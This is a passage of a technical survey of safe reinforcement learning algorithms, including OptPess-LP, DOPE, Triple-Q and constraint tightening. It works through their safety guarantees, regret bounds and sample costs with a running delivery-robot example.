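Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that pursue several rewards at once. They note that the existence of a strictly safe policy does not make learning safe if the agent doesn't know that policy. If the agent knows a strictly safe policy but not its costs, it can estimate the costs conservatively and still have zero violation. If it knows neither, it first has to search for such a policy, and they prove only that the total violation stays below a constant. For stepwise limits, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous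 Constraints* (2023) also calls violations unavoidable when the agent doesn't know the cost functions.

### Mistakes the agent cannot undo

The example assumes that the delivery robot returns to its dock after every run, even if it ended up in the basement. This assumption is generous, since a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly does not get another attempt. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore defines safety as the ability to return.

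Standard exploration theory assumes ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Its algorithms need this because of how they learn. R-MAX, for example, gives every poorly known transition a bonus as large as the highest possible reward, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar places. To learn about all of them, the agent must be able to get from wherever it ends up to the next one. Moldovan and Abbeel describe the assumption informally as a world in which any mistake can eventually be forgiven, and point out that most physical systems are not like that. Without a way back or a reset, a robot that goes through one wrong door can lose all its later reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) notes that such traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments.

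In Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, the agent starts at a home state $s_0$ with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible dynamics. It follows an exploration policy until a random recall time $T$ and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is safe at level $\theta$ if there is a return policy for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{the agent gets from } s_T \text{ back to } s_0 \text{ under } \pi_r)\big] \ \ge\ \theta,$$

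where the expectation averages over the belief and over chance during exploration. (They write $\delta$ for this level, the letter that other papers use for the probability of failure.)

The same return policy has to work for all the dynamics the agent considers possible, so the two-building problem also arises on the return journey. In one of their examples, the way home from a certain state is along an upper path in one world and a lower path in another, and both worlds are equally likely. A way home exists in both worlds, but the agent does not know which path it is, so it should not enter that state.

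Planning with the average of the possible dynamics is also unsafe. Suppose a robot must climb a slope to get home, and the slope is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so the robot gets home within ten attempts with probability 99.9%. Its real chance is 50%, because if the first attempt fails, so will all the others.

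A belief of this kind is prior knowledge, and it can be enough to find safe policies. But Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy is safe at a given level is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. Their proof turns 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into an agent's journey away from home and back. A 3SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, such as "X or Y or not Z". Each clause becomes a stage on the way home with three gates, and a gate is open only if its part of the clause is true. The agent considers every assignment equally likely. If it leaves home and waits at the far end, it has some chance of getting back only if some assignment opens at least one gate at every stage, which is exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

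They avoid this problem by using a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It uses the averaged dynamics but subtracts a penalty wherever the dynamics are uncertain. Every policy that meets the condition is safe under the belief, though the condition also rules out some safe policies. In one small test, the method estimated the chance of being stranded at twice its true value.

They tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so craters were traps. It started with satellite height data accurate to about a quarter of a metre. Over 15,000 steps, ordinary exploration reduced the map's uncertainty by 3,214 units of entropy before the rover got stuck in a crater. The reduction was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 at 0.70. Safety improved exploration here because a stranded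 rover can't explore any further. Even with the satellite data, a safety level of 1 was impossible.

### What a finite number of violations can teach

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept that an agent without a model can't avoid unsafe events during training, and they bound its exposure, the number of times it chooses an unsafe action.

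In the simplest case there is one state, and any action that can ever do damage counts as unsafe. The agent drops an action the first time it does damage. It never drops a safe action by mistake, because safe actions never do damage. If unsafe action $a$ does damage with probability $\mu_a$ per try, the agent needs $1/\mu_a$ tries on average to find out, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{exposure}] \ \le\ \sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}} \frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

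For three unsafe actions with damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the bound is $2 + 10 + 100 = 112$. The action least likely to cause damage accounts for 100 of that total. At most three damaging events occur, one per unsafe action, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the damage is.

With several states, the damage may come later. The agent works backwards: an action is unsafe if it can do damage at once or can lead to a state where every action is unsafe. Let $\rho_{\min}$ be the smallest non-zero transition probability, and let the lag $\ell$ be the longest wait before an unsafe action's damage can show. The expected number of samples needed to find all unsafe state-action pairs, and so also the expected exposure, is at most

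$$(\ell+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho_{\min}}\,\ln(SA+1).$$

For the delivery robot, with 80 pairs, $\rho_{\min} = 0.1$ and a lag of 3, the bound is about 14,000. Castellano and colleagues call the bound loose. It also assumes that the agent can sample any state and action at any time, which a robot stuck in a basement cannot do.

In their other paper, Castellano and colleagues extend the idea to damage budgets. The minimal budget $k_*(s,a)$ is the number of units of damage the agent must be able to afford if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards:

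$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s' \text{ possible}} \Big[ d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') \Big],$$

where $d$ is 1 if the transition can do damage and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the worst possible next state and then the best action there. It depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so the agent needs a complete list of transitions rather than accurate probabilities.

Seeing every possible transition at least once takes far fewer samples than estimating them all. If every possible transition has probability at least $\mu$, the chance of missing a particular one in $N$ tries is at most $(1-\mu)^N \le e^{-\mu N}$. There are at most $2S^2A$ transitions, counting each with and without damage, so the list is complete with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

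$$N \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\mu}\,\ln\frac{2S^2A}{\delta}$$

for each state and action. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the robot needs 111 samples per pair, or 8,880 in all. With $\mu = 0.001$ it needs a hundred times as many. An agent that has no lower bound on $\mu$ can never be sure its list is complete, so even this result depends on some prior knowledge.

### Why guarantees hold with probability 1−δ

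A single damaging event proves an action unsafe only if safe actions never do damage. If an action is instead acceptable when it does damage in at most 10% of tries, one bad result proves little, so Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test that weighs the evidence after every try. To distinguish a damage rate above 10% from one of 5% or less, with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an acceptable action, their bound allows about 146 tries of an unsafe action on average. The test gives no assurance about actions with damage rates between 5% and 10%.

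Noise has the same effect on expected costs, since an unsafe policy can by chance produce a series of runs without violations. More runs make this less likely but never impossible. An agent that relies on noisy data to leave its starting policy must therefore accept some chance of switching to an unsafe one.

The confidence radius in Liu and colleagues' algorithm contains $\ln(1/\delta)$, which becomes infinite as $\delta$ goes to zero, so an agent allowed no chance of failure would never learn enough to change its policy. Very small failure probabilities are still practical. For the robot, cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a million raises $Z$ from 24.7 to 35.5, so the same accuracy takes only 44% more visits.

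In Stradi and colleagues' analysis, all the error bars for costs hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, and all those for transitions hold with probability at least $1-4\delta$. Both sets therefore hold together with probability at least $1-5\delta$, and in that case every policy their safe algorithm uses meets the limit. With $\delta = 0.01$, the chance that no policy is unsafe is at least 95%. The remaining chance, at most 5%, is for the whole training run and is not the share of episodes that are unsafe. If the error bars fail, the theorem gives no guarantee, and many episodes could be unsafe. The probability also doesn't account for the risk that the assumptions are wrong, for example because someone waxes the floor halfway through training and changes the dynamics.

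### Knowledge that defeats the argument

Several kinds of prior knowledge can break the tie between the two buildings or make a wrong guess harmless:

- **A safe policy with slack** gives the agent a safe first move, and the slack leaves room for a small chance of trying something new.
- **Smoothness** means that similar states and actions have similar effects, so an agent with a safe starting point can draw conclusions about its neighbours before trying them.
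- **A model or abstraction** excludes some possible environments in advance, even if it describes only the features that matter for safety.
- **A simulator** lets the agent make its mistakes where they do no harm, as long as the simulator is close enough to reality.
- **Outside help** can come from someone who knows which door is dry, although Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that without further assumptions an agent must keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

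## Exploring outward from a policy known to be safe

Suppose the delivery robot starts with directions for its cautious route. Driving only that route is safe but teaches it little about the rest of the building. To do better, it has to try actions with unknown costs while keeping the expected cost of every run at or below the limit of 2. The route's slack of 1 leaves some room for this.

### How much exploration slack pays for

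Let $c_0$ be the expected cost of the known policy. Before each run the robot tosses a biased coin. With probability $\varepsilon$ it runs a policy it knows nothing about, and otherwise it runs the known one. No step costs more than 1, so the unknown policy costs at most $H$. The robot meets the limit if

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,c_0 + \varepsilon H \le \tau, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \varepsilon \le \frac{\tau - c_0}{H - c_0}.$$

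For the robot this is $(2-1)/(10-1) = 1/9$. In the two-building example, a robot that also knew a cautious route could go through door A on one run in nine. It would learn which building it was in on its first trip through that door, after nine runs on average.

The robot can deviate from the known route for only part of a run. If it follows its directions for nine steps and tries something new only at the tenth, the new action adds at most 1 to the cost, so the robot could do this on every run. A deviation that starts at step 6 can make five steps wet, so the robot can safely do that on at most one run in five.

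The calculation needs a known maximum cost, because no positive $\varepsilon$ would be safe if a single bad run could cost any amount. The constraint must also be on expected cost, because a run of the unknown policy may still cost 10. In 9,000 runs the robot would try the unknown policy about 1,000 times. If all 1,000 were entirely wet, the average cost would be $(1{,}000\times 10 + 8{,}000\times 1)/9{,}000 = 2$, exactly at the limit. This kind of exploration is unsuitable if one fully wet run would ruin the robot.

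If the robot tossed the same coin forever, it would also stay on its cautious route eight times out of nine. To keep its regret low, it has to use what it learns. For example, once it has confirmed that the fast route has a cost of 4, it can take that route on a third of its runs.

### Optimism for reward, pessimism for cost

The OptPess-LP algorithm of Liu and colleagues does this with the counts and error bars from the background section. It needs the known policy and its cost $c_0$, although the safety proof works equally well with an upper bound on $c_0$ that is below the limit. Each episode goes as follows:

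1. The agent updates its estimates $\hat P$, $\hat r$ and $\hat c$ of the transition probabilities, rewards and costs. It also updates the radius $\beta = \sqrt{Z/\max(N,1)}$ for each state, action and step.
2. It raises every reward estimate by a bonus: $\bar r = \hat r + \alpha\beta$, where $\alpha = 1 + SH + \dfrac{4H(1+SH)}{\tau - c_0}$.
3. It raises every cost estimate by a penalty: $\bar c = \hat c + (1+SH)\beta$. This is the pessimistic cost estimate.
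4. It computes what the known policy would cost under $\hat P$ and $\bar c$. If the answer is at least $(\tau + c_0)/2$, halfway between the policy's real cost and the limit, it runs the known policy.
5. Otherwise it solves a linear program for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among all those whose pessimistic cost is at most $\tau$, and runs that policy.

For the robot, the penalty is $201\beta$ and the bonus is $8{,}241\beta$. Both are largest for actions the robot has rarely tried. The bonus encourages it to take those actions, and the penalty limits how often it may.

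### Why the true cost never exceeds the estimate

Safety depends only on the penalty. For any policy $\pi$, let $\hat V(\pi)$ be its cost under $\hat P$ and $\bar c$, and let $V_c(\pi)$ be its true cost. A standard identity splits the difference into errors at single steps:

$$\hat V(\pi) - V_c(\pi) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big( \bar c(s_h,a_h) - c(s_h,a_h) + \sum_{s'}\big(\hat P - P\big)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big)\right].$$

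Here $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the true expected cost of the rest of the episode from state $s'$, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ averages over runs in the estimated model.

Suppose all the true values lie within their error bars. Then $\hat c$ is at most $\beta$ below the true cost, and since the penalty is $(1+SH)\beta$, the difference $\bar c - c$ is at least $SH\beta$. The second part can be negative, because the estimated model may overstate the probability of moving to dry places. But each of the $S$ probabilities is off by at most $\beta$, and the rest of the episode costs at most $H$, so this part is at least $-SH\beta$. The sum at each step is therefore never negative, so the estimate is never below the true cost.

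This holds for all policies simultaneously and in every episode. The linear program can therefore maximize reward over all policies that meet the limit in its calculations, because those policies also meet it in the actual building.

The reward bonus deals with a side effect of this caution. Early on, the best safe policy $\pi^*$ usually looks too expensive under the pessimistic estimate, so the linear program has to leave it out. A mixture of $\pi^*$ and the known policy is still allowed. If the estimate exceeds the true cost of $\pi^*$ by $g$, the weight on $\pi^*$ in this mixture can be at least

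$$\frac{\tau - c_0}{\tau - c_0 + 2g}.$$

For the robot this is $1/3$ if $g = 1$ and about $0.83$ if $g = 0.1$. The bonus is just large enough to make the mixture look at least as good as $\pi^*$ really is. With less slack, the weight is smaller and the bonus must be larger, which is why $\tau - c_0$ is in the denominator of $\alpha$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, OptPess-LP has zero violation, and its regret is at most of order

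$$\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK} \;+\; \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{(\tau-c_0)^2,\ \tau-c_0\}},$$

up to logarithms. For the robot, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is $179{,}000\sqrt{K} + 3.2\times10^9$. A robot that never leaves the cautious route has a regret of $2K$, which is the smaller of the two until about 11 billion episodes.

### 610 million runs on the cautious route

The linear program takes over only when the known policy passes the test in step 4, and with the paper's constants this takes extraordinarily long. Take the robot's 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with $K = 10^9$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Then

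$$Z = \ln\frac{16\times 20^2\times 4\times 10\times 10^9}{0.01} \approx 37.8.$$

Suppose that, in the best case, the robot never slips on the cautious route and its cost estimates are exactly right. After $N$ runs it has visited each of the route's ten state-action pairs $N$ times, so its estimate of the route's cost is

$$1 + 10\times 201\times\sqrt{37.8/N}.$$

This drops below 1.5 only when $N$ exceeds about $6.1\times10^8$. The robot therefore spends 61% of its billion episodes on the route it already knew, which would take about 1,160 years at one minute per episode. If it planned only a million episodes, it would never leave the route. A robot that slips has to wait even longer, because its visits are spread over more states.

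The route's cost of 1 was known from the start. The agent waits because the linear program has no solution until the agent's model is accurate enough.

Most of the delay comes from the factor of 201. The proof allows for all 20 next-state probabilities being wrong by the full radius, with each error as harmful as possible. If the costs were uncertain but the dynamics known, the factor would be 1 and the wait about 15,000 episodes. The pessimistic estimate also has no cap. An action the robot has never tried at a given step has a radius of $\sqrt{37.8}\approx 6.1$ and an estimated cost of about 1,240, although no step can cost more than 1. When the known route passes the test, it leaves 0.5 of estimated slack, so the robot may try such an action on about one run in 2,500, compared with one in nine for the simple coin toss.

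The proof requires these numbers, but a real robot might be safe with much smaller radii. If an engineer shrank the radii to explore sooner, the theorem would no longer apply.

### DOPE: a shorter wait

Liu and colleagues reported no experiments. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP with its published constants and found that it ran the known policy for very long stretches. One of their test problems has only three states, six steps and a limit of 3, yet the calculation above gives a wait of roughly 200,000 episodes for a planned run of a million episodes with $\delta = 0.01$.

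The DOPE algorithm keeps the reward bonus and cost penalty of OptPess-LP but adds a second kind of optimism. OptPess-LP plans with the single estimated model $\hat P$, whereas DOPE chooses a policy and a model together and may pick whichever model in the confidence set makes the plan look best. The chosen model may understate the cost, but the true cost can exceed the cost under that model by no more than the total transition penalty along the way, which DOPE has already added to the cost. With probability at least $1-5\delta$, every policy it runs is safe.

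Its regret bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, or about 4.5 for the robot. The bound on the initial phase drops from order $S^3AH^4/(\tau-c_0)^2$ to order $S^2AH^4/(\tau-c_0)^2$.

DOPE's error bars also depend on how variable a transition is. If a move from some location always ends in the same place, the error bars on its transition probabilities shrink like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. In the best case, where the robot never slips on its known route, the route satisfies DOPE's pessimistic constraint after about 410,000 episodes, or about nine months at one minute per episode. OptPess-LP takes roughly 1,500 times as long.

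Bura and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times on three small problems. In one, a wireless base station sends video to a device that can store up to 20 packets. The station's fast service delivers a packet 90% of the time, and its slow service 10% of the time. The aim is to keep the device from running out of packets while using the fast service on at most half of the steps, on average. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the known safe policy, then slowed towards square-root growth. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly when the experiment ended. Neither algorithm violated the constraint. The linear programming method of Efroni and colleagues had the lowest regret but violated the constraint substantially.

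The DOPE paper attributes the algorithm's advantage to double optimism. However, each algorithm used its own error bars, and DOPE's error bars shrink fastest when transitions are deterministic, as they all are in the three-state problem. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the advantage came from double optimism or from the error bars.

### Trying new policies from the first episode

Li and colleagues avoid the long initial phase by choosing randomly between policies from the start. In the first episode, their agent runs a completely random policy with probability $(\tau-c_0)/(H-c_0)$ and the known safe policy otherwise.

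In later episodes it first picks a promising candidate policy. The candidate only has to meet the limit under an optimistic estimate of its cost, so it may well be unsafe. The agent then computes a pessimistic bound $B$ on the candidate's cost, using the least favourable model in the confidence set, and caps $B$ at $H$. It runs the candidate with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\tau-c_0}{B-c_0}\right\}$$

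and the known policy otherwise. This is the slack calculation with $B$ in place of $H$. When the robot knows nothing, $B = 10$ and it runs the candidate on one run in nine. If the data bring $B$ down to 6, the share rises to one in five, and at $B = 4$ it is one in three. Once $B$ is 2 or less, the robot no longer needs the coin. Thanks to the cap, the share never falls below one in nine unless no candidate fits the data, which can happen only if the error bars fail.

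The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every executed policy is safe, where the coin toss is part of the policy. Once the coin lands on the candidate, the robot follows a policy whose expected cost may be well above 2. This hardly matters for a limit on average energy use, but for a limit on collisions, an engineer might prefer the policies of OptPess-LP, which meet the limit without a preliminary toss. Those policies can still have bad runs, since they may also choose actions at random.

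Starting to explore early doesn't guarantee fast learning. After $T$ episodes, the final policy falls short of the best safe one by at most order $1/\sqrt{T}$, but the bound contains the factor $H^2/(\tau-c_0)^2$, which is 100 for the robot. With the other factors included, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound exceeds the largest possible shortfall until about 3 trillion episodes.

Their main aim is to handle several objectives. Suppose the robot should deliver quickly and also save battery power. These goals conflict, so there is no single best policy. Given weights for the two goals, the algorithm learns a safe policy such that no other safe policy does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. It also learns one policy per goal, to estimate how well the robot could do on that goal alone. With two goals, each episode involves three runs, all under policies that meet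 the limit. A second version explores before anyone has chosen the weights, by seeking out whatever is still uncertain. It can then compute a safe policy for any weights without driving again.

The same method works for limits on the expected cost at a single step. Such a limit still averages over runs, so it is weaker than a rule that the robot must obey wherever it is. For example, a limit of 0.1 at step 5 allows the robot to be on wet floor at that step in one run out of ten.

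### When the safe policy's cost is unknown

People often trust a policy, such as a cautious hand-written driving program, without having measured its cost. If the policy really has positive slack, the agent can safely measure the cost by running the policy.

Li and colleagues have the agent run the known policy until its average observed cost is clearly below the limit. With one constraint, it stops after the first $t$ episodes for which

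$$\tau - \text{average cost} \ \ge\ 3H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4T/\delta)}{2t}}.$$

It then estimates $c_0$ as the average plus one third of the right-hand side. With high probability, this estimate is at least the true cost and leaves at least half the true slack.

For the robot, with $T = 10^9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this takes about 12,000 runs if the measured average is 1. At a minute per run, that is just over eight days. The robot then treats the route's cost as 1.33. Zero violation still holds, but the robot may try an unknown policy on only one run in 13 instead of one in nine.

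Liu and colleagues suggest a similar procedure in an appendix, but their error bar appears too small. It shrinks as episodes get longer, as if the steps were independent measurements of the average cost per step. But they need the total cost of an episode, which varies more as the episode gets longer if the route is either wet all the way or dry all the way.

### Too many states to count

OptPess-LP and DOPE keep counts for every state and solve linear programs whose size grows with the number of states, so neither would work for a robot that steers by camera.

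Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) replace the counts with features in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*. They assume that $d$ known numbers describe each state and action, and that the transition probabilities are linear in these numbers with unknown coefficients. The agent knows the reward and cost functions. Its error bars for a state and action shrink whenever it sees similar features elsewhere, even if it has never visited that state.

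Their algorithm scores each action by its optimistic reward plus $\lambda$ times a pessimistic measure of safety, and chooses high-scoring actions with higher probability. It does not solve a linear program. At $\lambda = 0$ the policy ignores the constraint. In each episode the agent searches by bisection for a small $\lambda$ whose policy meets the limit under the pessimistic estimate. If even the largest allowed $\lambda$ fails, it runs the known safe policy. Because the agent runs only the known policy or policies that pass this test, the probability that it ever runs an unsafe policy is at most $\delta$.

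The known policy runs in at most order $d^3H^4/(\tau-c_0)^2$ episodes, times a logarithm of $K$. With five features, ten steps and a slack of 1, this is about 35 million of a billion episodes, ignoring constants. Neither this bound nor the computing time depends on the number of states, such as the number of locations in the building. The regret is of order $\sqrt{d^5H^8K}/(\tau-c_0)$. An earlier algorithm for such problems, by Ghosh and colleagues, took about $K^H$ operations, or $10^{30}$ for a thousand episodes of ten steps, and bounded only the total violation.

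The guarantee holds only if the transition probabilities really are linear in the features.

### The price of small slack

All these algorithms get slower as the slack shrinks. In the table, the robot's limit stays at 2 while the cost of its known route rises. The calculations use a billion episodes inside the logarithms and $\delta = 0.01$.

| Slack of the known route | Largest safe share of runs with an unknown policy | Runs needed for 100 such tries | OptPess-LP's initial phase, in episodes | Bound of Li and colleagues on episodes needed to measure the route's cost |
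|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9 | 900 | $6.1\times10^8$ | 21,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 81 | 8,100 | $6.1\times10^{10}$ | 2.1 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 801 | 80,100 | $6.1\times10^{12}$ | 210 million |

Cutting the slack to a tenth makes safe tries about ten times rarer. It also increases the values in the last two columns a hundredfold, because measuring a cost ten times more accurately takes a hundred times as much data.

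Part of this price is unavoidable. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound by Pacchiano and colleagues for bandits. If an algorithm is safe in every round, its regret on some problem is at least of order

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{AK},\ \frac{1}{\xi^2}\right\},$$

up to logarithms, where $\xi$ is the slack. No better algorithm can remove the $1/\xi^2$. With 4 actions and a billion rounds, $\sqrt{AK}$ is about 63,000, so the slack term is the larger one only if the slack is below about 0.004.

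The known algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{K}/\xi$, so at a slack of $\xi = 0.1$ their bounds are about ten times the lower bound, apart from other factors. In 2025, Kitamura and colleagues called it an open question whether any safe algorithm can remove the $1/\xi$ factor from the $\sqrt{K}$ term.

In experiments by Bura and colleagues, DOPE had modestly lower regret when it started from less cautious policies, even though these bounds are better for policies with more slack. This is probably because a less cautious policy earns more reward during the initial phase, which outweighs the disadvantage of having less slack. For some problems, the paper gives the cost of its standard starting policies as 20% of the limit in one place and 10% in another. Either way, these policies had plenty of slack, so the experiments don't show what happens when a starting policy is only just below the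 limit.

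## Learning when no safe policy is known: tightened limits and simulators

The algorithms in the previous section start from a trusted policy. Without one, an agent in the real world may have to break its limit in the first episodes, as the two buildings showed. It can still try to keep the total violation small, or learn by trial and error in a simulator.

### Planning against a stricter limit

Constraint tightening means planning against a limit of $\tau - \varepsilon_k$ in episode $k$ instead of the real limit $\tau$. If the agent's estimates understate the cost of its chosen policy by no more than the margin $\varepsilon_k$, the policy still meets the real limit. The margin can shrink as the estimates improve.

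How fast the margin $\varepsilon_k$ should shrink depends on how fast the estimation errors shrink. Suppose the delivery robot underestimates the cost by exactly $1/\sqrt{k}$ in episode $k$, so its policy's true cost is $\tau - \varepsilon_k + 1/\sqrt{k}$. Each extra unit of cost adds 2 units of reward, because the fast route has 6 more units of reward and 3 more units of cost than the cautious route.

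| Margin in episode $k$ | Positive-part violation after 10,000 episodes | After a million | Regret after 10,000 episodes | After a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/k$ | 189 | 1,984 | −378 | −3,968 |
| $1/\sqrt{k}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1/k^{1/4}$ | 0 | 0 | 2,268 | 80,329 |
| 0.1 throughout | 8.6 | 8.6 | 1,603 | 196,003 |

A margin of $1/k$ shrinks so fast that every episode after the first is unsafe, and regret is negative because the robot breaks the limit. A margin of $1/k^{1/4}$ shrinks too slowly, so the robot is safe but gives up a lot of reward. The constant margin ends the violations after 100 episodes, but regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

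A real agent has only an upper bound on its errors, so its margin is usually larger than necessary. The UC-CURL algorithm applies the same idea to limits on long-run averages.

### OptPess-PrimalDual: a total that stops growing

Liu and colleagues designed OptPess-PrimalDual for an agent that knows the cost $c_0$ of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. The margin is

$$\varepsilon_k = 5H^2\sqrt{S^3A}\;\frac{L_k + 1}{\sqrt{k\,L_k}}, \qquad L_k = \ln\frac{16\,S^2AH\,k}{\delta}.$$

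Apart from the logarithm, it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$. Each episode goes as follows:

1. The agent raises every reward estimate by $(1+SH)\beta$ and lowers every cost estimate by the same amount, where $\beta$ is the error bar. Both estimates are therefore optimistic, whereas OptPess-LP is pessimistic about cost.
2. It finds the policy with the highest estimated reward minus $\lambda_k/\eta_k$ times the estimated cost, where $\eta_k = (\tau-c_0)H\sqrt{k}$. Like other primal-dual methods, it needs no linear program for this.
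3. It runs this policy and updates the multiplier: $\lambda_{k+1} = \max(0,\ \lambda_k + \tilde V_k + \varepsilon_k - \tau)$. Here $\tilde V_k$ is the policy's optimistic cost, or zero if that is negative.

The multiplier falls only if the estimated cost is below the tightened limit. It is also at least as large as the sum of all its past changes, which gives a bound on the net violation:

$$N(K) \ \le\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c(\pi_k) - \tilde V_k\big) + \lambda_{K+1} - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\varepsilon_k.$$

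The first sum is the total by which the estimates understate the cost, and its main term is at most $8H^2\sqrt{S^3AK L_K}$. The multiplier is at most a constant plus about $8H^2\sqrt{K}$. The formula for $\varepsilon_k$ makes the margins add up to about $10H^2\sqrt{S^3AKL_K}$, which is enough to cancel both growing terms. This leaves a constant from the early episodes, when the margin may be so large that no policy meets the tightened limit.

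Let $C$ be the number of episodes until the margin falls to half the slack, $(\tau-c_0)/2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the violation is at most of order

$$C\,(H-\tau) + H^2\sqrt{S^3A\,C}, \qquad C \text{ of order } \frac{H^4S^3A}{(\tau-c_0)^2},$$

up to logarithms. Neither term depends on $K$. But the bound applies to $\max(0, N(K))$, the positive part of the sum, and not to $P(K)$, the sum of the positive parts, so the theorem does not rule out unsafe episodes late in training.

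The constant is also very large. For the robot, with $\delta = 0.01$, the first margin is about 391,000, while the limit is 2. The tightened limit stays below zero for about 89 billion episodes, so even a completely dry route would not meet it. The margin reaches half the slack after about 1.5 trillion episodes, or 2.9 million years at one minute each, and the bound allows the worst possible violation in every one of those episodes.

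A huge margin does not make the early episodes cautious either. It raises the multiplier, so the agent favors the actions with the lowest estimated cost. Because the estimates are optimistic, these tend to be the actions it has tried least.

The margin reduces the reward by at most $\varepsilon_k H/(\tau-c_0)$ per episode. For the robot, this bound is 10 units of reward per unit of margin. These losses add up to order $\sqrt{K}$, so the regret bound grows at the same rate as that of OptPess-LP.

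### Searching for a safe policy first

Li and colleagues separate the unsafe part of training from the rest. Their agent knows neither a safe policy nor its cost, so it begins with an estimation phase used only to find a safe policy.

With a single constraint, the agent ignores reward in this phase and learns to keep its cost low. With several, a second learner puts more weight on whichever constraints have had the least slack so far, so that the agent cannot satisfy one by neglecting another. After each episode the agent adds up the slack it has observed, meaning the limit minus the measured cost. It stops once the smallest of these totals exceeds a threshold of order

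$$\big(H^2S\sqrt{A} + H\sqrt{n}\big)\sqrt{t},$$

up to logarithms, where $t$ is the number of episodes so far and $n$ the number of constraints. The threshold allows for noise and for the cost of learning, both of which grow like $\sqrt{t}$. If some policy has slack $\rho$ in every constraint, the total slack eventually grows like $\rho t$ and overtakes the threshold. The phase therefore lasts at most of order

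$$\frac{H^4S^2A + nH^2}{\rho^2}$$

episodes, again up to logarithms. For the robot this is about 16 million episodes if $\rho = 1$, or 30 years at one minute each, and 1.6 billion if $\rho = 0.1$. The agent does not need to know $\rho$, but the planned training run has to be longer than the search.

The agent's safe policy is then to pick one of the policies from the search at random before each run. Some of them may be unsafe, but with high probability their average cost is below the limit. The agent also has a cautious estimate of this policy's slack, which is at least half of $\rho$. It can now use the algorithm from the previous section, which mixes promising candidates with a known safe policy.

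With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy after the search is safe, and the total violation is at most $H$ times the length of the search. Safe episodes cannot cancel out unsafe ones in this total, so the guarantee is stronger than OptPess-PrimalDual's. The search is also shorter than the early phase of OptPess-PrimalDual by a factor of roughly $S$, which is 20 for the robot. The agent knows when the search is over, so people could keep out of the building until then. This would not help with an algorithm whose unsafe episodes may return at any time.

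### Triple-Q: no model of the dynamics

Both algorithms estimate transition probabilities, and the robot has up to 16,000 of them. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this with an algorithm called Triple-Q. It stores two numbers for every state, action and step, or 1,600 for the robot. One estimates the reward from there to the end of the episode. The other estimates the "utility", which reverses the cost by counting dry steps instead of wet ones, so the limit of two wet steps becomes a target of at least eight dry ones.

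The third quantity is a backlog $Z$, which the paper calls a virtual queue. It grows when the estimated utility falls short of the target plus a margin, and shrinks when the utility exceeds it. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$\text{estimated reward} + \frac{Z}{K^{0.2}} \times \text{estimated utility},$$

so $Z/K^{0.2}$ plays the role of the multiplier. Triple-Q updates $Z$ only once every $K^{0.6}$ episodes, because the two estimates need time to adjust to each new multiplier.

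The margin is proportional to $K^{-0.2}$ and stays fixed for the whole run. For a million episodes, $K^{-0.2}$ is 0.063, compared with 0.001 for $1/\sqrt{K}$. The larger margin comes with higher regret, of order $K^{0.8}$.

Wei, Liu and Ying describe the result as zero constraint violation, but they mean that the net violation over the whole run is at most zero. Individual episodes can be unsafe. The result also requires

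$$K \ \ge\ \left(\frac{16\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}}{\rho}\right)^5, \qquad \iota = 128\ln\big(\sqrt{2SAH}\,K\big),$$

which for the robot is more than $10^{57}$ episodes. The algorithm does not need to know the slack, but without it nobody can check whether a planned run is long enough.

### Moving the violations into a simulator

In a simulator, a robot can drive into the flooded basement any number of times without damage. Theorists usually assume a generative model, which is a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a next state sampled from the true transition probabilities. The agent can query any state without first reaching it, so it has no exploration problem.

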